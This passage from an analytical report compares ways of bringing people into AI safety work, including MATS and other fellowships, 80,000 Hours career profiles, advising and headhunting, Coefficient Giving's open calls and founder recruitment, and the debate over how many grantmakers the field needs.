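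The share of fellows who stay depends heavily on what the programme counts as staying. TechCongress can report that 24% of its fellows became congressional staff, or that two thirds work in the public sector and social impact. The same spending would look almost three times as effective by the second measure.

The calculation also ignores timing, so it counts no gain from a person who would have entered the field two years later. A funder who expects dangerous systems soon would value those two years highly. A more serious omission is displacement, which makes the calculation overstate the gain. If an employer has one vacancy and would have filled it anyway, a fellow who takes it adds nobody to the field, however much the fellowship changed that person's career. The gain is then only the difference between the fellow and the next candidate, and it depends on how many posts there are.

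### More finishers than posts

Kidd cites an estimate that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%. If both rates held for three years, the field would roughly double and MATS would get three to five times as many applications. Applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, are growing even faster.

Yet employers complain that they cannot find people. Both complaints make sense because the shortage is of senior staff. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many organisations lack researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations with money to hire therefore look for people who need almost no supervision and turn away promising candidates who need more.

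Research fellowships compete with employers for scarce supervisors, since every mentor at MATS might otherwise be supervising a new employee. In summer 2026, MATS had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Mentors may see the work as an easy way to try out future colleagues. Interviewees agreed that the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them or a reference from a trusted colleague.

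They disagreed about how long that takes. Some found a three-month project too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, which is an argument for MATS's long extensions. Others wanted four-week trials designed only for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Several also asked for standard written evaluations from mentors, because ordinary academic references praise everyone.

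The extension also gives fellows a desk and an income for another six months while they look for a job, and a research grant afterwards does much the same. Without a count of how many people go through these stages and never find a permanent job, outsiders cannot tell how far the funding trains people and how far it supports them while they wait. Kidd encourages applicants to do other programmes first to strengthen their applications, so more than one programme may count the same person as a success.

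In governance, interviewees complained that technically strong candidates don't understand how agencies, Congress and regulation work, and they thought this was hard to learn from reading. They valued time inside a congressional office or agency far more than a policy paper written alone. MATS held fewer interviews on governance, but these answers are some evidence that placements suit people who want to work in government better than seasonal research fellowships do.

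AI may make it even harder for newcomers to enter the field. The organisations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI systems do more of it. They expect to value people who can choose good research questions, manage others and catch AI's mistakes. Experienced engineers already get much more out of these tools than beginners, who tend to accept poor code. Kidd has considered a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers, which would add supervisors more directly than another class of newcomers would.

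Coefficient Giving has started to use MATS to train grantmakers. Its technical AI safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, takes fellows as junior grantmakers, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. They help investigate grants and work out what new organisations are needed, and they may draft part of a call for proposals. The shortage of grantmakers that Luke Muehlhauser described is one of the field's less visible gaps, and a few months of supervised work seems a sensible way to find people who could fill it. In this stream, MATS's funder also chooses and supervises the fellows, and may later hire them.

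## Career profiles, advising and transition grants

The shortage of grantmakers also prompted the careers charity 80,000 Hours to publish a career profile of AI safety grantmaking in August 2026. The profile is a free guide that argues for this line of work and explains how to get into it. It is a much cheaper tactic than a fellowship because writing a profile takes some interviews and a writer's time.

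### How 80,000 Hours builds a profile

80,000 Hours wrote its grantmaking profile after several funders told it about the shortage of grantmakers. The profile starts with how much money grantmakers will have to manage. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. One outside estimate puts future giving by Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation at $37–100 billion a year across all causes, once both companies go public.

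In the profile, 80,000 Hours then considers the objection that good projects would find funding without another grantmaker. It replies that promising projects are often hard to spot and may not survive the wait for a slower funder. It concedes that other funders may have had good reasons for passing over a project, and that a new grantmaker has to work out whether they did.

Personal fit for grantmaking depends on knowing enough about AI safety to judge a plan and on being a good judge of people. 80,000 Hours suggests that readers look for evidence in their own past that they judge people well, such as having hired people who then did very well. It also lists drawbacks, including the stress of rejecting applicants and the possibility that the experience will count for little outside AI safety.

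The last part suggests that readers start by taking an introductory course, finding a more junior job in the field, or practising by assessing grants that Effective Altruism Funds has already made. The page ends with current vacancies and a form for requesting a conversation with an adviser.

The profile's author used to work at Coefficient Giving and drew heavily on interviews with grantmakers there, so its description of the job is well informed but close to an employer's own account of its vacancies.

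### Advising, the job board and headhunting

On an advising call, an adviser talks through a person's career plans and may introduce them to people in the field. The job board lists selected vacancies. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours published figures for both services:

| Year | Advising applications | Advising calls | Vacancies listed | Clicks on vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
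| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 1,820 | 146,532 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 4,317 | 431,602 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 5,498 | 961,519 |

80,000 Hours held about one advising call for every three applications in 2020 and one for every seven in 2024. It says staffing is the main limit on growth, and it has raised its bar for accepting applicants. Clicks on its job board also grew faster than the number of vacancies, from about 80 per vacancy to 175.

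80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a job or another opportunity, such as a volunteer project, through its job board in 2024. It thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. For its *Half-year update* on late 2025, it surveyed 91 employers. At the 45 that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates had come from the board. More weak candidates were also coming from the board than in 2024.

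In 2023, 80,000 Hours restarted a headhunting service that gives hiring managers lists of suitable people. By mid-2025 it had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. By then, software had cut the staff time per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, reports a database of more than 16,000 candidates and 187 searches in a single quarter. Yet about half the people employers eventually hired for the roles it searched for had never been in the database.

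The tactic is therefore cheap per reader but not cheap overall. 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million in 2024, which comes to $73,000 for each of the 142 known placements, or about $24,000 if the true number is three times as high. These figures overstate the job board's cost per placement because the budget also paid for a podcast, the advisers and a good deal of marketing. But they also understate it by counting people who would have found the same jobs without the board.

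Reaching more readers did not reliably bring in better recruits. Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships. Its 2025 analysis suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

### Policy, security and grantmaking

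In 2017, 80,000 Hours published Miles Brundage's guide to working in AI policy, which described a gap when few employers existed to fill it. By August 2021, CSET and GovAI had several dozen full-time posts between them. Grants created those posts, so the guide can at most have helped to supply applicants.

One such applicant was Catherine Brewer, whose career history Bergal (2026) included in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university while searching the internet for career advice. At Oxford, Brewer joined the effective altruism group, then did two summer fellowships, the second at GovAI, and applied to Open Philanthropy on graduating. Brewer said the people in Oxford and the GovAI fellowship had mattered most.

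80,000 Hours has also profiled information security, the work of protecting computer systems and data from intruders. The field still had a staffing gap in 2026. Coefficient Giving was working out its strategy for the field, and one of its grantmakers was helping Heron AI Security with a shortlist of the most pressing problems. The gap is hard to fill partly because Coefficient Giving wants several years of work experience for its specialist security posts. A career guide can persuade experienced engineers to move, but students who read it won't be ready for these posts for years.

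The grantmaking profile is too recent to have led to many hires. The employers already existed, and Coefficient Giving was advertising posts three months before the profile came out. 80,000 Hours expects the field to need dozens of new grantmakers, so even a few suitable readers would make a noticeable difference.

### Paying for the move

Someone who follows a profile's advice may have to study or go without a salary for months. Open Philanthropy offered grants to cover this, first called "early-career funding", and later opened them to people further on in their careers. Its call for applications, *Career development and transition funding*, included many tracks from an 80,000 Hours list among those it might support. A reader could therefore ask Open Philanthropy to fund a career plan based on 80,000 Hours' advice.

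The grants were meant for a wide range of people. Examples in *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition* include a machine learning professor who wants a year's sabbatical to explore work on AI safety or governance, a computational biologist who needs four months to learn about screening orders for synthetic DNA, and someone who wants to go to journalism school.

Open Philanthropy recorded $4,830,145 in early-career funding for 2022. Its *Support for career development and transitions* lists $6,759,767 in commitments from 2022 to 2024. If the two totals don't overlap, they come to about $11.6 million. Neither total shows how many people received grants. If the average grant were $40,000, a guess based on the yearly stipend in Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship, the money would have supported 170 to 290 people, depending on the overlap. The grants covered all global catastrophic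 risks, so only some of these people went into AI.

Open Philanthropy gave a further $753,162 to help people who had planned career changes around grants from a single funder, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Coefficient Giving now accepts applications from individuals through a wider call, listed as *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, and makes most decisions within three months. It has also awarded about $13 million to organisations that help people move into high-impact careers in all its causes, from global health to AI. It had expected to spend about $5 million but received 474 applications, 111 of which reached a second stage.

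Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund had resolved his worries about money and career stability, and that knowing someone was willing to bet on him had encouraged him. He went on to MATS, and says Apollo would not exist without it.

Bergal quotes a grantmaker who had received one of Open Philanthropy's career grants and thought it had mainly saved time. The grantmaker believed they would probably have found a way into AI governance anyway, but that the grant made them useful much faster. For a funder in a hurry, saving that time may be enough to justify the money.

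### What people say brought them into the field

In an early survey to measure its effect, 80,000 Hours (2014) asked users whether engaging with it had "caused you to significantly change your career plans", and urged them to be "brutally honest". Of those who answered, 66 said yes and 139 said no. Staff then read each person's short description of their old and new plans and decided which changes counted.

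80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) counted 107 significant plan changes by December 2013, including cases added from the organization's coaching records. It defined a significant plan change as a shift of at least 20% in someone's plans that was plausibly due to 80,000 Hours, so a person could count without having changed jobs.

The 2022 user survey used a stricter test. Of 1,021 people who said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, 266 had taken a different job or course and put the chance that they would not otherwise have done so at 30% or more. If they judged those chances correctly, which is hard to do, 80,000 Hours should have caused more than about 80 of the moves (30% of 266). Staff rated only 19 of the cases among the most impressive and another 69 as moderately impressive. These figures cover all fields, not just AI.

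In 2022, 80,000 Hours recruited survey respondents in ways that favoured people with positive outcomes to report. It advertised the survey in its newsletter and podcast, and emailed people it had already recorded as successes. Team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had helped. The organisation also emailed rejected advising applicants, which reduces the bias a little. Even among these respondents, 59% said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their careers, and 61% had heard of effective altruism before they found 80,000 Hours.

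Open Philanthropy instead surveyed people who were already doing the work or seemed likely to. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes its first survey, which 217 invited people took in late 2020. Most worked on, or were interested in, problems affecting the long-term future, and Open Philanthropy had chosen them because it expected their careers to do unusual good. They described how they had come to the work, listed whatever had increased their likely impact compared with their peers, and picked the four most important items. Later they rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups.

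80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups all ranked near the top on every measure. Among the 34 items, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, and books, articles and other writings received 20–30%. The results were much more even than in a scenario Open Philanthropy had thought plausible, in which a few efforts would have over 100 times the effect of the others.

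The answers depended a good deal on how Open Philanthropy asked. Local groups ranked first or joint first when people answered in their own words, but between fourth and seventh when they chose from a list. In a close reading of 50 responses, about a fifth of people named one organisation or piece of writing as a top influence early in the survey, then preferred a different one when they saw the list. The survey wasn't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the things on the list. Rose also points out that the survey captured mostly success stories. Someone who read a profile, applied for jobs for a year and gave up would not have been invited to take it.

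Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey of 329 people in 2023. Of these, 25% named a university group among their top four influences, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named the Centre for Effective Altruism's conferences. In all, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding.

Bergal, who works on that team, warns that the team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and that respondents may have had its grantees in mind because it was asking. The results mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. She thinks people more often came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas many now encounter it directly.

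Because each person could name four influences, several funded programmes can claim the same recruit. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected as a student to go into finance. On a call with 80,000 Hours, he learned that he was being too perfectionist about AI safety careers and got introductions to people in the field. He already knew some of them but hadn't dared to ask. He also credits a novel published online, a summer school, the effective altruism group at Cambridge and a year of internships. The call clearly helped him, but nobody could say how much of his career was due to it.

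These surveys are reasonable evidence that 80,000 Hours has reached many of the people who now work on AI risk, but much weaker evidence of how many of them would not be doing that work without it. As with the MATS waiting list, 80,000 Hours could learn more by tracking the careers of advising applicants just above and just below its bar for acceptance.

### Rejected applicants and unfilled posts

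A successful career profile can attract far more applicants than there are posts. The argument over this intensified in May 2026, after Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving appealed for grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that his organisation often hired fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds. It had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

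One reader replied that organisations contradicted themselves by announcing that the field was desperate for people and then telling rejected applicants that there had been too many good candidates and too little money. The reader objected most to the standard advice to apply if in doubt, because people spent hours on applications that employers would never seriously consider. The reader thought employers should say so if they expect a thousand hours of prior work in AI safety. The reader also doubted that any advertised post drew fewer than ten qualified people, but offered no figures.

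Another reader, who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had stopped urging suitable friends to apply. He had asked Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, why bright young people couldn't fill the gap, and took his answer to mean that the jobs required about six years' experience. He thought the job advertisements should say so if that was true.

Muehlhauser disagreed with that account of the requirements. Senior and specialist posts did need experience, but his team had hired four generalists during or soon after their studies, and all had moved large sums within 18 months. But Coefficient Giving could take on only so many new recruits before it had to find more experienced people to manage them. Hazell added that many clever, committed candidates lacked other qualities the job required.

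The employers' reply matches what MATS heard from hiring managers about a shortage of supervisors, but seniority alone doesn't get people into the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, policy and consulting. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career move they had made. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that employers want experience in AI safety itself, or something very near it, which few people could have acquired when the field was so small.

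Some evidence from 80,000 Hours also supports the applicants. In 2025 it said that the number of worthwhile roles was the main limit on its headhunting service, and that it could easily have produced more lists of candidates. However, many of the people who got the jobs came from elsewhere.

The problem is made worse because reaching an extra reader takes the publisher almost no money or effort, while an extra unsuccessful application takes several hours of the applicant's time and some of the employer's. The grantmaking profile warns that even entry-level posts are hard to get, then tells readers that their qualifications may be more relevant than they think and that they should apply if a role seems to fit. That may be good advice for the few people whom employers would otherwise miss. The profile would be fairer to everyone else if it also gave the number of applicants for each recent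 post and the experience of those hired.

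## Open calls for proposals and recruiting founders for named gaps

Coefficient Giving is short of grantmakers partly because it changed how it fills gaps. In 2025 it put a good deal of effort into requests for proposals (RFPs). In January 2026 it closed its AI governance RFP to free staff for active grantmaking, which means looking for people to start organisations it thinks are missing.

The choice between an open call and recruiting founders matters most when no organisation is working on the gap. An open call can fill the gap only if a capable person already wants to start the organisation and comes across the call. A grantmaker who recruits founders can also approach people who have never considered starting one, but each new organisation takes much more of the grantmaker's time.

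### The calls of 2025

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research offered roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if enough good applications came in. It covered 21 research areas, such as testing whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims and reading a model's internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite topics and set a high bar for three others, including the search for entirely new ways to align systems far more capable than people.

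Open Philanthropy admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and did not claim these were the most important. This lean towards familiar areas is a general weakness of requests for proposals. If nobody at the funder understands a topic, it is unlikely to make the list, and applicants have little reason to propose it.

Coefficient Giving already had a separate call open on AI governance. Its *Request for Proposals* covered technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, international agreements, law, and analysis of how AI risks might unfold. Strong applications could get money from Good Ventures or from more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about such grants.

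| | Technical AI safety | AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| First step for applicants | 300-word expression of interest | Form taking up to an hour |
| Target for first reply | Two weeks | Three weeks, usually one |
| Target after a full proposal | Funding decision in about two months | Three weeks to decide whether to investigate |
| Usual size of grant | $50,000 to $5 million | $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years |
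| New organisations | Eligible, with a higher bar | Usually only to house one focused project |

The technical call may have found more good work than Open Philanthropy had budgeted for. Its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and Coefficient Giving says the call contributed to the increase. The total includes grants made outside the call, so it doesn't show how far spending on the call passed $40 million. One grant that Good Ventures links to the call gave Redwood Research, an established nonprofit, $1.1 million for collaborations with outside researchers.

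Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published the number of applications or awards for either call, but a comparable British call gives some idea of the odds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. A well-publicised call can evidently reach hundreds of researchers whom a grantmaker would not have time to find individually.

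The table's figures on delay are also incomplete because they are target reply times. Open Philanthropy warned that it would reply more slowly after the technical call closed on 15 April 2025, since most of its staff had moved on to other stages of the project. Applicants it had asked to revise and resubmit had until July, so the slower replies mainly affected people it had encouraged to continue.

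A funder can also change its plans while applicants wait. Coefficient Giving closed its request for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, it announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. It said it would still review the proposals but expected to support fewer than first announced.

### Why the governance call closed

Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the governance call open indefinitely, but had warned that it might pause the call if it lacked staff to judge the applications. When it closed the call, it said it was happy with the applications it had funded so far but wanted to spend more staff time on gaps it had identified itself. Its call for projects that bring new people into work on AI risk was still open in March 2026, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026).

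Nearly two months before the governance call closed, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (December 2025) that most of the work that would help the world handle advanced AI probably had no significant project behind it. He said this was mainly because funders received no promising applications to do it. His examples included policy work in important countries that funders had neglected, better model specifications (documents that set out how an AI system should behave) and parts of information security.

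The terms of the RFPs may have contributed to the lack of applications. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for new organisations in the technical call. In the governance call, it usually treated new organisations with several lines of work as out of scope, and researchers did better with an established institution behind them. Someone who wanted to found a general AI policy institute in a country without one would have found little encouragement in either call. These rules were a sensible way to avoid weak applications, but they made the calls a poor way to create institutions.

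In his post of May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser described his team's alternative. Grantmakers identify a critical gap, headhunt a strong founder for a project to address it, and then help the founder get the project going quickly and on an ambitious scale. He thought the field needed dozens of new projects, among them:

- a credible scorecard of AI companies
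- technology for monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning that some AI systems write out before they answer
- ways to verify that the parties to an agreement on AI are keeping to it
- more specialised outside auditors of AI companies

At each step, the funder does work that an RFP leaves to the applicant. MATS describes some of this work in its listing for fellows who train as grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. The fellows assess in writing how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, interview outside experts, and try to persuade potential grantees to take on neglected work. Much of this work may be wasted if nobody suitable agrees to lead the project.

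Grantmakers can also use the method to change an existing organisation. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker posting as "cb" gave the example of a colleague who was helping Heron AI Security with its shortlist of security problems and with new programmes to address them. Working with an existing organisation avoids the search for a founder, which is probably the hardest step, but it is only possible where one already does work close enough to the gap.

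Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, accepts that new grantees take far more labour per dollar at first, but he expects that work to lead to greater capacity later. He also warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. An open call for proposals offers some protection against this because applicants can propose things the funder hadn't thought of. A founder recruited to carry out a funder's plan has less reason to say the plan is wrong.

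### New organisations and where they came from

Muehlhauser wrote that his team had "strong success" with creating grantees, much of it from finding people outside the team's networks who went on to build large organisations, but he named none of the grantees. One reader gave examples from elsewhere, such as focused research organisations (nonprofits set up to solve one technical problem), but did not explain how any of them began.

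Coefficient Giving has since described two new organisations in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Geoffrey Irving leads the larger one, Resolution, which aims to expand rigorous research on alignment. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far and slightly more than it gave to all technical AI safety work in 2025. The other is an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is setting it up with an initial $10 million.

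Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. Coefficient Giving doesn't say who first proposed Resolution or how much work its staff had already done. If Tsimerman already had the idea and wanted to do it, the 12 days show how quickly Coefficient Giving can now judge a proposal from a very distinguished founder. If its staff had spent months working out that mathematicians were an untapped source of researchers and choosing whom to approach, most of the work came before the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's account of both organisations ends with the funding, before any hiring, so neither gap can yet be counted as staffed.

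CSET, where Open Philanthropy identified the gap and backed a leader to fill it, is the best documented case from idea to staffing. Even with $55 million and a well-connected director, the centre took about three years from the first planning sessions to reach 50 staff. A new scorecard or auditor could be much smaller, but its founder would still have to hire people and win the trust of the companies or officials meant to use its work.

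MATS began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who thought there should be a summer programme to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. Berger includes MATS among the grantees that did not look especially promising at first but later became some of the most important. The students had the idea and the funder only had to notice it, whereas a grantmaker with a list of missing institutions might have recruited someone to start a training programme. The same students would have had to do more to win funding under the 2025 calls, since even the technical one held new organisations to a higher standard.

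In 2026 Coefficient Giving also started *Project Tailwind*, which combines the two methods. It is a public call for people who want to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives, and Coefficient Giving also looks for founders through talent scouts, direct approaches, pitch days with other organisations and a bounty for referrals that lead to successful founders. Promising candidates submit a proposal, and especially strong ones can go straight to a short pitch meeting. Founders may pay themselves and their teams competitive salaries, because the funder thinks talent is the tightest constraint. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request for Proposals* listing for the project offers "substantial founder autonomy", which should reduce the risk of treating founders as subcontractors.

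Tailwind removes an obstacle that the earlier RFPs created for founders, but it is too new to tell whether good founders were waiting for such an invitation. Coefficient Giving particularly wants staff from the leading AI companies to apply, and some of them already work on safety. When one of these people leaves to start an organisation, the field gains the new organisation's work minus what its founder would have done at the company.

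### The dispute over grantmakers

Muehlhauser argued for hiring grantmakers because each could direct a large amount of money. He expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Good Ventures alone was likely to provide around $1 billion for AI grants in 2026, and dozens of other donors wanted advice. He conceded that founders were also scarce, but argued that grantmakers could find more by spending longer on the search.

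By Muehlhauser's own account, money that a missing grantmaker would have granted is usually delayed by a year, so hiring one mostly makes $30 million available a year earlier. That may still be very valuable if dangerous AI systems are close, but it is worth much less than $30 million of work that would otherwise never have happened.

#### Scott Alexander's comparison

The writer Scott Alexander noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on temporary recommenders, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars, largely to organisations that seem good and short of money. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million, including MATS and METR. He couldn't see how the fund could be doing good work if Coefficient Giving needed many more full-time specialists, as it said it did. He argued that if this kind of grantmaking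 is easy, the larger funder should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, the smaller fund should stop.

Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good grantee might still lack money. He also distinguished opportunistic grantmaking, which funds applicants, from active grantmaking, which usually takes far more time and knowledge. As far as he knew, nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants were opportunistic. He expected his own team to spend most of the time gained from the hiring round on strategy and active grantmaking.

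This answers Alexander on new organisations. Part-time recommenders can ask what an applicant has achieved, and many applicants are former Coefficient Giving grantees whose records someone else has already examined. A scorecard that nobody has created yet has no record to examine, and its future founder hasn't applied for a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also planned to give only $20–40 million, according to *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), compared with more than $1 billion for AI safety at Coefficient Giving.

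Coefficient Giving's later conduct suggests, however, that Alexander had a point about grants to existing organisations. It shortened its investigations and cut steps from its approval process, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, wrote in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, funders across AI safety had become less demanding about investigation than a year before.

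Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. Berger had warned in March that time spent creating new grantees might keep AI giving from rising dramatically that year. Giving rose anyway, probably because approvals were faster and grants were much bigger. Most of the grants above $20 million that the organisation has ever made for global catastrophic risks came in 2026. That year's awards to established groups included more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI.

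The amount of money moved is therefore a poor measure of how many grantmakers the field needs. One recommendation of $160 million was larger than all of the technical team's 200-odd grants in 2025 combined, though it surely took less work. The staff shortage probably affects small grants and new organisations much more than it affects the total amount moved.

#### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

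Marcus Abramovitch, another reader, tried to measure the shortage. He extrapolated an earlier estimate of the field's size to about 1,400 full-time equivalents in 2026 and assumed about 50 full-time grantmakers. That gives 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten people. He thought a typical grantmaker could handle many more, especially since some grants are renewals that need little review. He added that many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

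The grantmaker "cb" answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one. In cb's view, the relevant number was how many people could work in the field with funding, and much of Coefficient Giving's active grantmaking is meant to bring such people in. cb added that renewals also take time when grantmakers help with strategy or important hires. Abramovitch agreed that drawing people into the field takes longer, but found the rest unconvincing. He wrote that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, anyone would conclude that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. He also thought the number of potential workers was too vague to be useful, since it could include nearly everyone.

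His ratio is less surprising when compared with Muehlhauser's $30 million. GovAI spent about $300,000 per staff member in 2025 ($11.9 million divided by 40). At that rate, $30 million would fund 100 people for one year or 33 people for three. Large grants often run for two or three years, so a grantmaker who moves $30 million in a year may be responsible for only slightly more people than Abramovitch's 28. The estimate is rough because GovAI's budget included fitting out an office and paying short-term fellows, while a technical group would spend more on computing.

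We still can't tell from the ratio whether another grantmaker would be useful. Twenty-eight could be plenty if the job is renewing grants to good organisations, but far too many if each grantmaker spends half the year searching for a founder. Another commenter thought the field had rather few grantmakers for its size compared with fields such as space technology, where applications run to 75 pages and need specialist reviewers.

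#### Recruiting founders or becoming one

Abramovitch's other objection is harder to answer. He argued that if a funder has more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and start projects. Buhl, a commenter who had done some work helping new organisations start, similarly thought that founding one organisation yourself is usually more effective than getting others to found a couple, because it is hard to convey a vision or find talented people who aren't already doing something as good.

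Muehlhauser's reply in principle is that a recruiter can reach founders outside the usual circles, and that one grantmaker can help several of them. That would do more good than founding a single organisation if the recruits are as good and would otherwise have done something less useful. Aaron Scher, in a July comment, thought the value of more grantmakers depended mainly on whether active grantmaking works. He said he had seen no evidence that justified confidence that it does, and suspected it was very hard because most field building is. CSET and perhaps Resolution show that a funder can create a large institution, but two examples don't give a success rate. Coefficient Giving could supply one by publishing how many gaps its staff tried to fill, how many founders they approached, and how many of the resulting organisations were still operating two years later.

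Coefficient Giving has had trouble hiring grantmakers, which is a separate issue from how many it needs. Muehlhauser said in May that too few people had applied, but according to a rejection email that a commenter later posted, there were more than 1,500 applications. Both can be true if he meant suitable applicants. He told another reader that his team would rather leave positions unfilled than hire people below its bar, partly because managers' time is also scarce. That choice is defensible, but it means the shortage depends on Coefficient Giving's standards as well as on the supply of people.

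Some commenters suggested trying out more people as grantmakers, and Peter Slattery proposed letting a wider group make very small grants, or work part time, and giving larger budgets to those who did well. Several schemes already spread the work in a similar way. Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to researchers, although FAR.AI funds only people nominated by experts because, according to its *Grantmaking* page, it is also short of evaluators. In April 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of AI safety projects that need money, with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000 to test it.

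These schemes would suit small grants, where a mistake costs little and a grantmaker's record builds up quickly. They are less likely to help with a missing auditor or scorecard, because someone has to find a founder and persuade them to take it on. But making 50 small grants is useful practice for choosing a founder, because the grantmaker sees many people try to carry out a plan.

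## Comparing the tactics on speed, cost and added effect

A funder can use published dates and budgets to estimate roughly how soon a new centre, a fellowship or a search for a founder puts qualified people to work on a gap, and what a year of their work costs. It is much harder to tell how many of those people would have done the work anyway, especially after late 2022, when ChatGPT made AI a subject of general interest.

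### From a named gap to its first use

For a fair comparison, the clock starts when someone began planning for a gap or working on it. It stops when a government body or AI company first used the result, by inviting a witness, taking in a fellow, citing a report or hiring a graduate of the programme. One example of each tactic gives these dates:

| Example | Gap named | First money | First full-time staff | First documented use | Years from gap to use |
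|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre: CSET | 2018 | January 2019 | 2019 | June 2019 | About 1 |
| Group that left a university: GovAI | 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | June 2019 | About 3 |
| Placement fellowship: TechCongress | 2015 or earlier | Unknown | 2016 (first fellows) | 2016 | 1 or more |
| Research fellowship: MATS | 2019 or earlier | 2019 | Unknown, after the first cohort | Unknown, by March 2026 | Unknown |
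| Career profile: 2017 guide to AI policy | 2017 or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Recruited founder: Resolution | Unknown | 2026 | Unknown | None reported | Unknown |

CSET moved quickly. Six months after its first grant, it had 30 people (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). Toner had testified the month before to a commission that advises Congress on China, recommending changes to immigration rules and a larger American role in setting technical standards.

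GovAI's first documented use was at the same hearing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) lists Jeffrey Ding as GovAI's China lead and a doctoral candidate at Oxford, but CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI* presents him as one of CSET's witnesses. Even if he had ties to both, adding up the two centres' achievements would count his testimony twice.

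The hearing is also a lenient test of whether officials used CSET's work. Toner had studied Chinese AI in Beijing before CSET existed, so the five months between the grant and her testimony mostly show how fast a well-funded centre can hire people who already know a subject. A stricter test is whether officials relied on the centre's own research. By August 2021 CSET could point to citations in reports by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service, which puts the interval between grant and use at up to three years.

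TechCongress had people in government within a year of starting because placement fellowships are designed to send them there. The Horizon Institute has placed fellows since 2022, but the dates of its first funding and first staff are unknown.

MATS took longer to start. It received its first grant in 2019, but a 2025 list of AI safety organisations gives its founding year as 2021. Coefficient Giving says MATS alumni now make up "a meaningful portion of safety staff" at some of the biggest companies and government institutes, but doesn't say when the first of them was hired.

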